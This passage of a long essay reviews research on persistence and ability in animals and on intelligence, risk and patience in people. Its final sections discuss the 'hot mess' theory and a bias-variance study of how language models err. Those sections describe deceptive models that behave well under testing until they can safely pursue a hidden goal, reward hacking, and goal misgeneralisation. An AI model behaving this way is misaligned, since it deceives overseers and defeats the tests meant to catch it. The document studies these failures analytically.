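| B | 5% | 20 minutes | 64% | 13 minutes |
| C | 50% | 20 minutes | over 99% | 2 minutes |

Animals A and B are equally skilled, but B succeeds more than six times as often because it keeps trying. A researcher who judged ability by success would wrongly conclude that B was cleverer. Working time is also a misleading measure of persistence, because C is as willing to persist as B but opens the box so quickly that it works no longer than A.

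Similarly, successful raccoons in Laramie spent less time on each door as they learned. A female called Willowherb took more than 30 seconds to open her first door in 2016, but less than five seconds when she met the box again in 2017. She had presumably become more skilled, and her shorter time is not evidence that she had become less persistent.

The same problem affects comparisons between species. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues describe an experiment in which wolves were "more persistent (and consequently more successful)" than dogs. If persistence explains the wolves' success, that success isn't independent evidence that cleverer animals are more persistent.

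To separate ability from persistence, a researcher would need to measure them in different tasks. Measuring persistence requires a box that cannot be opened, so that skilled animals don't stop sooner because they have succeeded. Measuring ability requires a task in which extra time doesn't help, such as a single choice between two containers. The same animals should take both tests, and half should start with the sealed box in case failing to open it discourages them in the second test. They should also be equally hungry, because hunger could affect both results.

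A researcher could test whether becoming more capable makes an animal more persistent by training one group of animals to open several kinds of latch. A second group would get the same food for the same amount of work on boxes that open at random, which would reward persistence without teaching skill. Both groups would then get an unfamiliar sealed box. If the first group kept trying longer, the extra skill would be the likely reason.

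### Wolves and dogs with food they cannot reach

In *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018) measured persistence in 12 wolves and 17 dogs that had been hand-raised and kept in packs under the same conditions. Each animal went without its evening meal and the next morning found a perforated plastic ball full of sausage and meat chained to the ground in its enclosure. It could smell the food but could not get it out. In most cases, it got a similar test with a length of pipe one and a half to three months later. No person was in the enclosure, because dogs often turn to people when they meet a problem. A test ended only when the animal had left the object alone for five minutes.

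Every wolf in the analysis tried to get at the food in both tests, but three of 17 dogs ignored the ball and five of 15 ignored the pipe. Wolves also spent longer working on the objects (p < 0.001). Animals that worked longer on the ball tended to work longer on the pipe (rank correlation 0.71), although the difference between the two species may explain part of this consistency.

Dogs that never tried counted as having worked for almost no time, so the result doesn't separate them from dogs that tried but soon gave up. The main analysis also excluded one dog's result with the pipe as an outlier, because he had worked on it for 1,361 seconds (nearly 23 minutes). Excluding that result makes dogs look less persistent.

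Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two species feed. Wolves succeed in only 10% to 49% of hunts, so they would starve if they gave up easily, whereas dogs mostly scavenge what people throw away. The difference also appears early. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that wolf puppies explored a strange room more than dog puppies did at five weeks. At six and eight weeks, the wolf puppies that interacted with new objects did so for longer than the dog puppies that did.

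Wolves have also done better than dogs at telling visual patterns apart, a task in which persistence should matter less than with a puzzle box. Wolves may therefore be both more capable in some respects and more persistent. But two species provide only one comparison, and their different ways of feeding could explain the difference in persistence even if intelligence plays no part.

The wolves also show that wariness and persistence can go together. In an earlier experiment with adult animals, all 11 wolves approached a new object, compared with seven of 13 dogs. The wolves were slower to touch it and fled from it more often, but they investigated it for longer. But within each species, Rao and colleagues found that the individuals quickest to touch the ball or pipe worked on it longest. They thought a quick approach probably reflected interest more than a lack of fear, since it was unrelated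 to whether the animal's posture looked confident or insecure.

### When an animal should give up

The wolves gained nothing from their extra effort, but it could still have been reasonable, because they couldn't have known at the start that the task was impossible. How long an animal should try depends on how likely it thinks the box is to open, how skilled it is, and what else it could do with the time.

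Suppose two animals each start with a 50% expectation that a box can be opened. If it can, the more skilled animal has a 20% chance of opening it in any minute, and the less skilled one has a 5% chance. After ten minutes of failure, the skilled animal should put the chance that the box can be opened at about 10%, because it would probably have succeeded by then. The less skilled animal should still put it at 37%, since it might easily have missed the solution.

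Each animal should continue as long as

chance that the box opens × chance of opening it in the next minute > cost of a minute,

where the cost is a fraction of the food's value. If a minute costs 1% of the food's value, the skilled animal should give up after 14 minutes and the less skilled one after 28. If a minute costs 3%, the skilled animal should try for eight minutes, and the less skilled one should not try at all. Greater skill can therefore make it sensible to persist for less time or for more, depending on how costly time is.

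Captive animals often do well with puzzle boxes, perhaps partly because a zoo animal has little else to do, while a wild possum that concentrates on a box may not notice a predator. If a wolf expects most of its attempts to get food to fail, it has less reason than a dog to treat early failure as a sign that food is out of reach.

Persistence is a mistake when the animal has enough information to know that it should stop. In one analysis by Rao and colleagues, the wolves appeared to work less on the pipe, perhaps because they had learned from the ball that working on such objects was futile. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, and every animal had the ball first. A clearer test would use many boxes, with sealed ones in one colour and openable ones in another. An animal that had learned the difference should soon leave the sealed boxes alone, even if it would work on the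 others for a long time.

An animal learns more about whether a puzzle box can be opened by trying a new action than by repeating the same bite for the tenth time. In both wolves and dogs, the animals that worked longest also tried the most kinds of action, so they were probably doing more than repeating themselves. But an animal that works longer has more time to try different actions. It would be more informative to measure how long each animal continued after it stopped trying anything new.

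## Intelligence, risk-taking and persistence in people

A puzzle box tests an animal's ability and persistence at the same time. In people, researchers can measure the two separately by giving them an intelligence test and then having them make choices about gambles, delayed payments or failing projects. Most of this research compares different people, so it can't show how one person would change if they became more capable.

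People who do well on one test of reasoning, memory or vocabulary also tend to do well on others, so psychologists often treat the scores as measures of a general cognitive ability. This ability is narrower than capability, since money, experience and knowledge of a particular task also affect how well people achieve their goals.

### Gambles for money

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, tested a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults at home. Participants had 90 seconds to match symbols to digits and 90 seconds to name as many animals as they could. Then 452 of them worked through 20 choices between a sure payment and a coin toss for €300 or nothing. The sure payment started at zero and rose by €10 with each choice, up to €190. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to one of these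 choices, picked at random, which gave them a reason to choose sincerely.

The coin toss was worth €150 on average, but 78% of participants switched to the sure payment before it reached that amount, and the median participant switched at €80. People with higher ability tended to be less risk-averse, with a correlation of −0.233 between ability and risk aversion. A person at the 84th percentile of ability typically switched at a payment about €12 higher than a person in the middle did. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone of above-average ability has about a 57% chance of also being more willing than average to take risks, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The link weakened somewhat when the researchers controlled for education and income.

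Such a link could have several explanations. People may turn down a good bet because they consider it in isolation and dislike the prospect of winning nothing. If they saw it as one of many bets over a lifetime, they would notice that accepting good odds pays in the long run. Taking this wider view requires mental effort, so abler people may do it more often. Risk tolerance might also increase ability, if people who tolerate risk choose surroundings that develop their abilities.

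The German result is much stronger than average. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies of gambles in which people could only gain, with 90,723 participants. The average correlation was −0.07, which corresponds to a 52% chance rather than 57%. In 41 studies of gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss, the correlation was 0.01. In 12 studies of losses alone, it was −0.05, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lilleholt concluded that people's attitudes to risk may be largely separate from their intelligence.

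### Carelessness that looks like caution

Even the small correlation for gains may not reflect people's risk preferences. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) proposed that more able people make fewer mistakes, and that researchers misread the mistakes as a preference.

Their example is the German list, with the amounts in dollars. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, takes the gamble in the first 15 rows, where the sure payment is at most $140. He has no preference at $150 and takes the sure payment in the last four rows. Someone who ticks boxes at random takes the gamble about ten times. A consistent person with the same count would give up a gamble worth $150 on average for a sure $100, so a researcher who counted gambles would conclude that the random ticker was risk-averse,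 even though he may have no view about risk.

Some people choose inconsistently. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe a study of 672 Swiss students in which 5.7% switched back and forth between the gamble and the sure payment as they went down a list of choices. More able students did this less often (r = −0.21).

If mistakes produce the link between ability and risk aversion, a different list of choices should be able to reverse it. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested this online with a large sample of Danish adults. Participants first spent ten minutes on 20 puzzles in which they completed a pattern of symbols. They also went through a list of ten choices between a fairly safe coin toss, which paid 30 or 50 crowns, and a riskier one, which paid 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220 crowns down the list. About a year later, many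 completed a second list with different amounts. A risk-neutral person would make two safe choices on the first list and five on the second.

Suppose that a careful person would make *k* safe choices out of ten. If she instead chooses at random in a proportion *e* of her decisions, the expected number of safe choices is

*k* + (5 − *k*) × *e*.

Her mistakes pull the total towards five, so they make her look more cautious if *k* is below five and less cautious if *k* is above five.

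For example, imagine people who value a prize of *x* crowns at *x*^0.7, so each extra crown matters a little less than the one before. They are all equally and moderately risk-averse. The table gives the average number of safe choices they would make on the two Danish lists.

| How often they choose at random | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 7 |
| In 40% of decisions | 3.8 | 6.2 |
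| Always | 5 | 5 |

The careless people would seem the most cautious to a researcher who used only the first list and the boldest to one who used only the second.

The Danish results follow this pattern. The correlation between ability and the number of safe choices was −0.073 on the first list (1,756 people) and +0.114 on the second (1,142 people). Among the 905 people who completed both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. A single attitude to risk can hardly explain why the more able people in this group tended to take more risks on one list and fewer on the other.

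The researchers' fitted lines also point to random choice. They predict 4.8 safe choices on the first list and 5.0 on the second for someone who solved none of the puzzles, almost exactly what random choice would produce. For someone who solved all 20, they predict 3.9 and 6.2. Andersson and colleagues found no remaining link between ability and risk aversion when they used a statistical model that let more able people make fewer errors.

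#### How much the errors explain

Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues looked for the same effect across 30 studies, which gave 62 correlations from 18,422 people. The average correlation was −0.03, and the true average probably lies between −0.08 and 0.02. The correlations averaged −0.10 on tasks where a random chooser would look more risk-averse than a risk-neutral person, 0.01 on tasks with the opposite bias, and 0.02 on balanced tasks.

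This comparison supports the error explanation less firmly than the Danish experiment does. The researchers listed the German study among those that make random choosers look risk-seeking, which contradicts their own worked example. Lilleholt had also compared studies by the design of their gambles, including how often the riskier option paid at least as well on average. He found that no feature explained the differences among studies of gains. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues reanalysed his data with their own method and found that the task's bias did matter.

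That reanalysis also gave an average correlation of −0.05, with a range from −0.07 to −0.03 that excludes zero. The 2022 finding of "no credible association" is therefore partly due to its smaller number of studies. The estimates of −0.03, −0.05 and −0.07 are close together, and all suggest a very weak link or none.

Random choice also explains the original German result less well than the worked example suggests. A random chooser takes the gamble ten times, fewer than a risk-neutral person but more than the median participant, who took it about eight times. A random chooser would therefore have looked more willing to take risks than most Germans in the study.

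However, the interviewers went down the list of 20 choices only until a participant chose the sure payment. They then asked whether the participant would also prefer every higher payment. Everybody said yes, and the interviewer filled in the remaining rows. Suppose a woman prefers the gamble in the first ten rows and the sure payment in the rest, but picks the wrong option by accident 5% of the time. If she answered every row separately, her slips in the two directions would cancel out, and she would average ten gambles. Under the interviewers' procedure she would average fewer than eight, because one early slip towards the sure payment decides all the later rows, unless she notices it when the interviewer checks.

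Slips may therefore have contributed to the German correlation, but they can't easily explain another finding from the same study. Participants also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, a question that involved no list or arithmetic, and abler people gave themselves higher ratings. Abler Germans may still be slightly more willing to take risks, or may at least think of themselves that way.

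### Better gambles rather than more gambles

In *Cognitive function is associated with risk aversion in community-based older persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2011) found that people with lower cognitive scores were more risk-averse (r = −0.17). They offered 369 people without dementia, whose average age was 83, ten choices between a sure $15 and a coin toss for a larger prize or nothing. The coin toss paid more on average only if the prize was above $30. The cognitive score combined 19 tests of memory, speed and reasoning.

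The table compares the quarter of participants with the lowest scores and the quarter with the highest on five of the ten choices.

| Prize for heads | Average value of the coin toss | Lowest quarter who took it | Highest quarter who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.79 | $10.90 | 34% | 15% |
| $27.20 | $13.60 | 39% | 29% |
| $34.98 | $17.49 | 44% | 48% |
| $64.96 | $32.48 | 41% | 65% |
| $151.19 | $75.60 | 70% | 84% |

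The low scorers were more than twice as likely to take the worst gamble, and less likely to take the good ones. Over all ten choices, the two groups took almost the same number of gambles, 384 and 386. The statistical model still rated the low scorers as more risk-averse because it ruled out a preference for risk. It counted turning down a good gamble as risk aversion, but taking a bad one as indifference to risk at most.

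In this experiment, abler people were better at telling which risks were worth taking, but no bolder overall. Andersson and colleagues' review of behaviour outside the laboratory suggests the same. People with lower ability are more likely to smoke and to commit crimes, but less likely to own shares, which usually pay off in the long run. Among investors, abler people tend to hold less risky portfolios. Income, upbringing and opportunity also affect all these behaviours, so the comparisons can't show that ability is the cause.

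More able people seem to be better at avoiding bad gambles, which is a form of prudence. Ability seems to have little effect on how much risk people will accept when the odds are equally clear to everyone. A study that only counted gambles could miss the difference in judgement, because the good risks that more able people take can offset the bad ones they avoid.

### Waiting for a larger payment

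Intelligence is more closely related to patience than to risk aversion. Researchers usually measure patience through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. They offer people a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. Someone of above-average intelligence therefore has about a 57% chance of being more patient than average. This link is modest, but about three times as strong as the average link between intelligence and risk aversion in gambles for gains.

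Dohmen and colleagues found a weaker link between ability and patience in the German population. They offered 500 participants a series of choices between €100 immediately and a larger sum in 12 months. The annual return for waiting started at 2.5% and rose by 2.5 percentage points with each choice. The median participant required a return of nearly 30% to wait. The correlation between ability and impatience was −0.124, and a person at the 84th percentile of ability would accept a return almost four percentage points lower than a person of median ability would.

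People who need money urgently have a good reason to take it immediately, whatever their ability. The researchers therefore controlled for income and for whether participants could find €1,000 within two weeks in an emergency, and the link between ability and patience remained. They also considered whether more able people might only look patient. A clever participant who wanted money at once could choose the larger, later payment, because its return was better than a bank would offer, and borrow from the bank in the meantime. About 37% of participants said they had thought about market interest rates, and more able people were more likely to say so. After the researchers controlled for this, more able people still appeared more patient, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

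Carelessness is less likely to explain the link between ability and patience than the link between ability and risk-taking. The interviewers again filled in the rest of the list once a participant switched, but this time the switch was from the immediate payment to the delayed one. A careless person who switched early by accident, or who overlooked the delay and chose the larger sum, would look patient. If less able participants made more of these mistakes, the true link between ability and patience would be stronger than the measured one. The same may not be true of the studies in the 2008 meta-analysis, which used a variety of tasks. Two lists with opposite biases, like those in the Danish experiment, would settle the question.

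Some experiments temporarily burden people's memory, which comes closer to changing their ability than comparing people who already differ. Dohmen and colleagues describe one in which people who had to remember a seven-digit number more often chose an unhealthy snack over a healthier but less enjoyable one. In another, a similar burden made people more impatient and more risk-averse. These results suggest that patience depends partly on spare mental capacity. But Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues warn that distracted people also make more mistakes, which might look like impatience or caution, depending on the task. A few minutes of distraction is also very different from a lasting change in ability.

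Waiting a year for a payment does not require much persistence, since the participants had nothing to do in the meantime. It also does not show restraint, because they waited to get more money, and taking the €100 would not have left anyone else worse off.

### Grit and ability

Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007), in *Grit*, studied grit, a trait closer to goal persistence, which they defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. They measured it with a questionnaire on which people rated how well statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" described them. Grit was not positively related to intelligence.

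Among students at one elite American university, those with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, were slightly less gritty (r = −0.20). This doesn't show that ability makes people give up, because selective admission could produce the same correlation even if ability and grit are unrelated in the population. If a university admits applicants who are either exceptionally able or exceptionally hard-working, those who get in with lower test scores will mostly be the hard workers.

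A larger body of evidence suggests that grit and cognitive ability are nearly unrelated. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado about Grit*, combined results from 88 samples with 66,807 people and found a correlation of only about 0.05. Grit was very strongly related to conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, dependable and hard-working, and may be largely the same trait. Of the three traits, only patience has a clear link with ability. The links with grit and risk aversion are so weak that an intelligence test would be almost useless for predicting either.

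Greater conscientiousness doesn't seem to explain the abler Germans' patience either. Dohmen and colleagues gave participants a short personality questionnaire, and controlling for conscientiousness and four other traits hardly changed the link between ability and patience.

Questionnaires are an imperfect measure of persistence because people rate themselves and may do so by comparison with those around them. A student who works hard among classmates who work even harder may rate herself as lazy. If abler people more often have hard-working classmates and colleagues, they may underrate their own grit, which would hide a real link between ability and persistence. On the other hand, persistent people may score higher on intelligence tests because they have studied more or don't give up on difficult questions, which is the same problem as with puzzle boxes.

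### Knowing when to give up

Persistence does not always help people achieve their aims. *When the going gets tough* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2015) found that grittier people were less willing to give up on tasks they were failing, even when they were likely to lose something by persisting. One might expect more able people to persist only when it was worthwhile. An average correlation near zero could then hide two opposite effects, with more able people staying longer at promising tasks and leaving hopeless ones sooner, just as the older Americans' total number of gambles hid a difference in which gambles they took.

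Research on sunk costs provides a partial test. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and can't recover. Suppose a man has spent £8,000 repairing a car and needs another £4,000 to finish, but the repaired car will be worth only £3,000. He should stop, because finishing would cost more than the car would be worth. If he carries on to avoid wasting the £8,000, he is showing the sunk-cost effect.

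Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, compared how university students with higher and lower SAT scores responded to many problems of judgement. The higher-scoring students were no less prone to the sunk-cost effect. The students probably differed less in ability than the general population does, which makes a link harder to detect, and an imaginary loss may not feel like a real one. Even so, the result does not support the idea that abler people are generally better at ignoring what they have already spent.

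Sunk costs are only one reason why people persist for too long. The man with the car may also wrongly believe that he can finish the repairs for £1,000. A more able person might estimate the cost better and stop sooner, even if he was just as reluctant to waste the £8,000. The sunk-cost problems don't test this, because the prospects are usually given. A closer test would give people anagrams, some of them impossible, and pay them for each one they solved within a fixed time. More able people might leave the impossible anagrams sooner because they had worked through the likely combinations of letters, or stay longer because they were used to succeeding. The researchers would also need to check that people who left early weren't giving up on anagrams they could have solved.

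## Whether smarter systems behave less consistently

A man who keeps paying for repairs that will cost more than his car is worth is working against his own aims. Circular preferences can have the same effect. Suppose a man prefers a green car to a red one, a blue car to a green one, and a red car to a blue one, and will pay £100 to swap any car for one he prefers. If he starts with a red car, a dealer can sell him the green one, then the blue one, then the red one again. He ends up with the car he started with and £300 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the process.

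Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is why Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to make their preferences increasingly consistent. A capable agent would notice that it was losing money, work out why, and change one of the three preferences. Similar arguments apply to inconsistent attitudes to gambles. According to these arguments, an agent that nobody could exploit in these ways would behave as if it were maximising its expected utility. More capable agents should then be more consistent in the outcomes they pursue.

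The argument's main weakness is that an agent has reason to remove an inconsistency only if keeping it would be worse for the agent than removing it. The man loses nothing unless he meets such a dealer. Even then, he could stop the losses without changing his tastes, by refusing to buy back any car he has sold. An agent with thousands of preferences would also have to find the conflicts among them, and might do better to put the effort into something else. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent can often tolerate its inconsistencies. The commenter thought this less true of agents with unlimited ambitions, which could work on becoming consistent early for the sake of later gains.

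The argument also leaves open what a consistent agent would want. Its strongest preference might be to switch itself off whenever somebody asked, and no dealer could exploit that preference.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein hypothesized that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single consistent set of goals explains less of what they do. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal, and small changes to the prompt could change what they did. He thought that as a system becomes more complex, it should become harder to make it pursue only one goal.

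To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked it by coherence (one person had two roles). He did not tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them.

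Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. At the same level of intelligence, the scientists ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this difference, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce.

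The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Although the trend was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the average rankings, Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the disagreement casts doubt on what the coherence rankings measured. He described the survey as a pilot and recommended repeating it with clearer definitions and a broader group of people.

Part of the trouble may lie in the coherence question, which he had phrased in three ways. He asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. The commenter on RobertM's post who thought that intelligent agents can often tolerate their inconsistencies also pointed out that an entity can do well on one phrasing and badly on another. A woman who runs a business,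 raises children and plays in a band has no single goal, but she may manage all three without any of them interfering with the others. A thermostat does well on the first phrasing simply because it does only one thing.

The intelligence question did not measure capability, because people were told to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. A brilliant person who never finishes anything would rank high for intelligence and low for coherence, and might achieve very little.

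### Extending the rankings to advanced AI

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very intelligent machines is unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion extends the trend to systems more intelligent than anything on the list, which is justified only if whatever makes the more intelligent entities seem less coherent would also affect those systems.

The causes are probably different in each category. A company often becomes more capable by hiring people, who bring their own aims. An animal with a larger brain can do more things, so its behaviour is harder to summarise. Developers make an AI model more capable by training it, and if they reward it for completing tasks, they also train it not to defeat its own efforts. The models in the survey dated from 2023 or earlier, before developers relied heavily on such training. If the causes do differ, the three downward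 trends don't establish a general law that would apply to the next kind of system.

The way the scientists chose the entities may have created some of the trend. A charity might become well known because its staff are very clever or because it has pursued one aim doggedly. Among famous institutions, the less clever ones will then tend to be the dogged ones, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general. The same effect could make students with high test scores look less gritty at a selective university. It is less likely to explain the results for animals, which don't have to be clever or single-minded for someone to think of them.

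Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that people may understand intelligent entities less well. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain fewer of the crow's actions. If so, the rankings partly measure how much an entity puzzles people, and a machine much cleverer than its observers could seem incoherent while following an excellent plan.

He also allowed that the trend might reverse, since sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, as people perhaps do when they set up an organisation with a mission. He suggested watching for a point at which intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, and treating it as a warning. Until then, he expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, so it would not surprise people as a treacherous turn would.

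Even a real decline in coherence might not make AI systems less effective. Sohl-Dickstein described an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effectiveness of 9, while an agent with an ability of 100 that applies only half has an effectiveness of 50. Similarly, people have far more conflicting aims than bacteria do, but they can still kill bacteria with disinfectant. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to give his conclusions much support, which seems a fair verdict on the survey.

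### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced people's opinions with measurements of how language models go wrong. They used a standard statistical result that splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 12 on one attempt and 14 on another. Its average answer is 13, so its squared bias is 3², or 9. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so its variance is 1², or 1. The squared errors of the two attempts are 4 and 16, which average 10, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. If a second model answers 7 and 13, its average is exactly right, so its average squared error of 9 is all variance.

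Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The first model scores 10% and the second 100%. A low score means a model tends to fail in the same way each time, as it would if it were consistently pursuing the wrong goal, while a high score means its failures vary between attempts.

The measure describes the composition of the error, not its size. In this invented example, Model B is much better than the other model.

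| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

Model B has lower bias and lower variance than Model A, so it is more accurate and varies less between attempts. Its error-incoherence is three times as high because its bias is lower by a much larger factor than its variance. A model can therefore become more consistent in the everyday sense while its error-incoherence rises.

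### What happens when models reason for longer

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. For most multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

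When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. They call this their "most robust finding" in their revised blog post. The pattern was almost identical for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

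Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. One commenter on LessWrong called the finding trivial for this reason. Harder tasks cause more slips of every kind, and nobody would expect errors from pursuing a wrong goal to increase as quickly, so slips should make up a larger share of the errors.

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median amount of reasoning, and each software repair's attempts at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

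*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer attempts end in more varied answers, but argues that the experiment can't show why. The correlation may have nothing to do with the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can lead to almost any of them, so longer attempts would end in more varied answers whoever was reasoning.

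Another of the paper's results suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make errors less consistent. Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A larger budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and it also improved accuracy. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may help a model notice its mistakes and go back. When a model reasons for longer without a larger budget, it may instead be because it has gone off track.

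The researchers also tried ensembling, which means combining several attempts into one answer. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. If Model B in the table averaged six attempts, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 33%. Ensembling is easy for exam questions but often impossible for an AI agent, because actions such as deleting a company's records can't be repeated and averaged.

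### What happens when models get larger

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

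The researchers found a clearer trend in models they trained themselves. They trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by moving downhill one step at a time. They then let each model take its own steps, each starting where the previous one ended. Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for models of every size, although it levelled off in the smaller models once they got stuck. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

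RobertM objected that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. The small models ended up in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. A weak darts player who aims at the bullseye may consistently hit the wall below the board. If he became stronger, his throws would land higher even though his target was the same. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing because a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a particular way. It can, but the forecasts depend on how that tendency would change if the ability improved. A fall in bias shows that a model has learned the right objective only if its earlier bias came from pursuing a wrong one.

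The experiment also gave every model a correct objective to imitate, and Hägele and colleagues believe their other tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded either. They accept that the results could differ when developers reward the wrong thing. A model trained on a flawed objective gets better at pursuing it as it becomes more capable, but the gap between that objective and what people intended remains.

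Suppose Model B's squared bias of 0.02 comes entirely from such a flaw. If further training reduced its variance from 0.06 to 0.002, its error-incoherence would fall from 75% to about 9%, and nearly all its remaining error would come from consistently doing the wrong thing. The researchers therefore think their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. For the same reason, their forecast that failures will resemble industrial accidents may not hold for systems whose training rewarded the wrong outcome.

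### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence". In February 2026, RobertM argued that this name made it easy for readers to confuse a ratio with the ordinary meaning of the word. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a superhuman model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is extremely incoherent. He saw no reason to find such incoherence reassuring.

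RobertM also thought the paper had reported its results on model size selectively. He wrote that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He softened an initially stronger claim after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out that several comparisons showed no clear pattern.

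One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author said the paper had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few mistakes a model makes or whether the mistakes within a single attempt are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

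In a second reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy writing in the original blog post but defended the findings. He thought it was hard to say whether coherence generally rose or fell with size, because that depends on how much weight each experiment deserves. He concluded that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on a given task more coherent. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" and similarly concludes that smarter models "are not consistently more coherent". The evidence supports this claim, which is much weaker than the original hypothesis that getting smarter makes an agent less coherent.

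Some commenters found the paper's premise absurd, because AI companies are openly trying to build systems that stay on course through long tasks, and are succeeding. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are working to reduce the total number of errors, but are not deliberately trying to change how those errors divide into bias and variance. Both can be right, because a model that finishes 95% of its long tasks behaves consistently most of the time, and its failures on the other 5% could still be random.

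#### Whether the measure could detect a hidden goal

RobertM complained that the paper practically assumed there would be no deceptive systems, which behave well until they can safely do otherwise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. But the bias would appear only once the system acted on its goal. During a test, it would give the answers its developers wanted, and its few errors might be ordinary slips. If so, its error-incoherence would be high, and RobertM pointed out that it would look both incoherent and friendly.

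Johnston thought the measure could still provide some indirect evidence. One worry about advanced AI is that training might produce very general abilities without fixing what the system uses them for. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. He cited an agent that learned to run to the right in a platform game instead of going after a coin. If powerful models mostly fail at random, that counts slightly against this worry. Johnston described the paper's results as extremely weak evidence, though he was pleased that someone had found a way to study the question.

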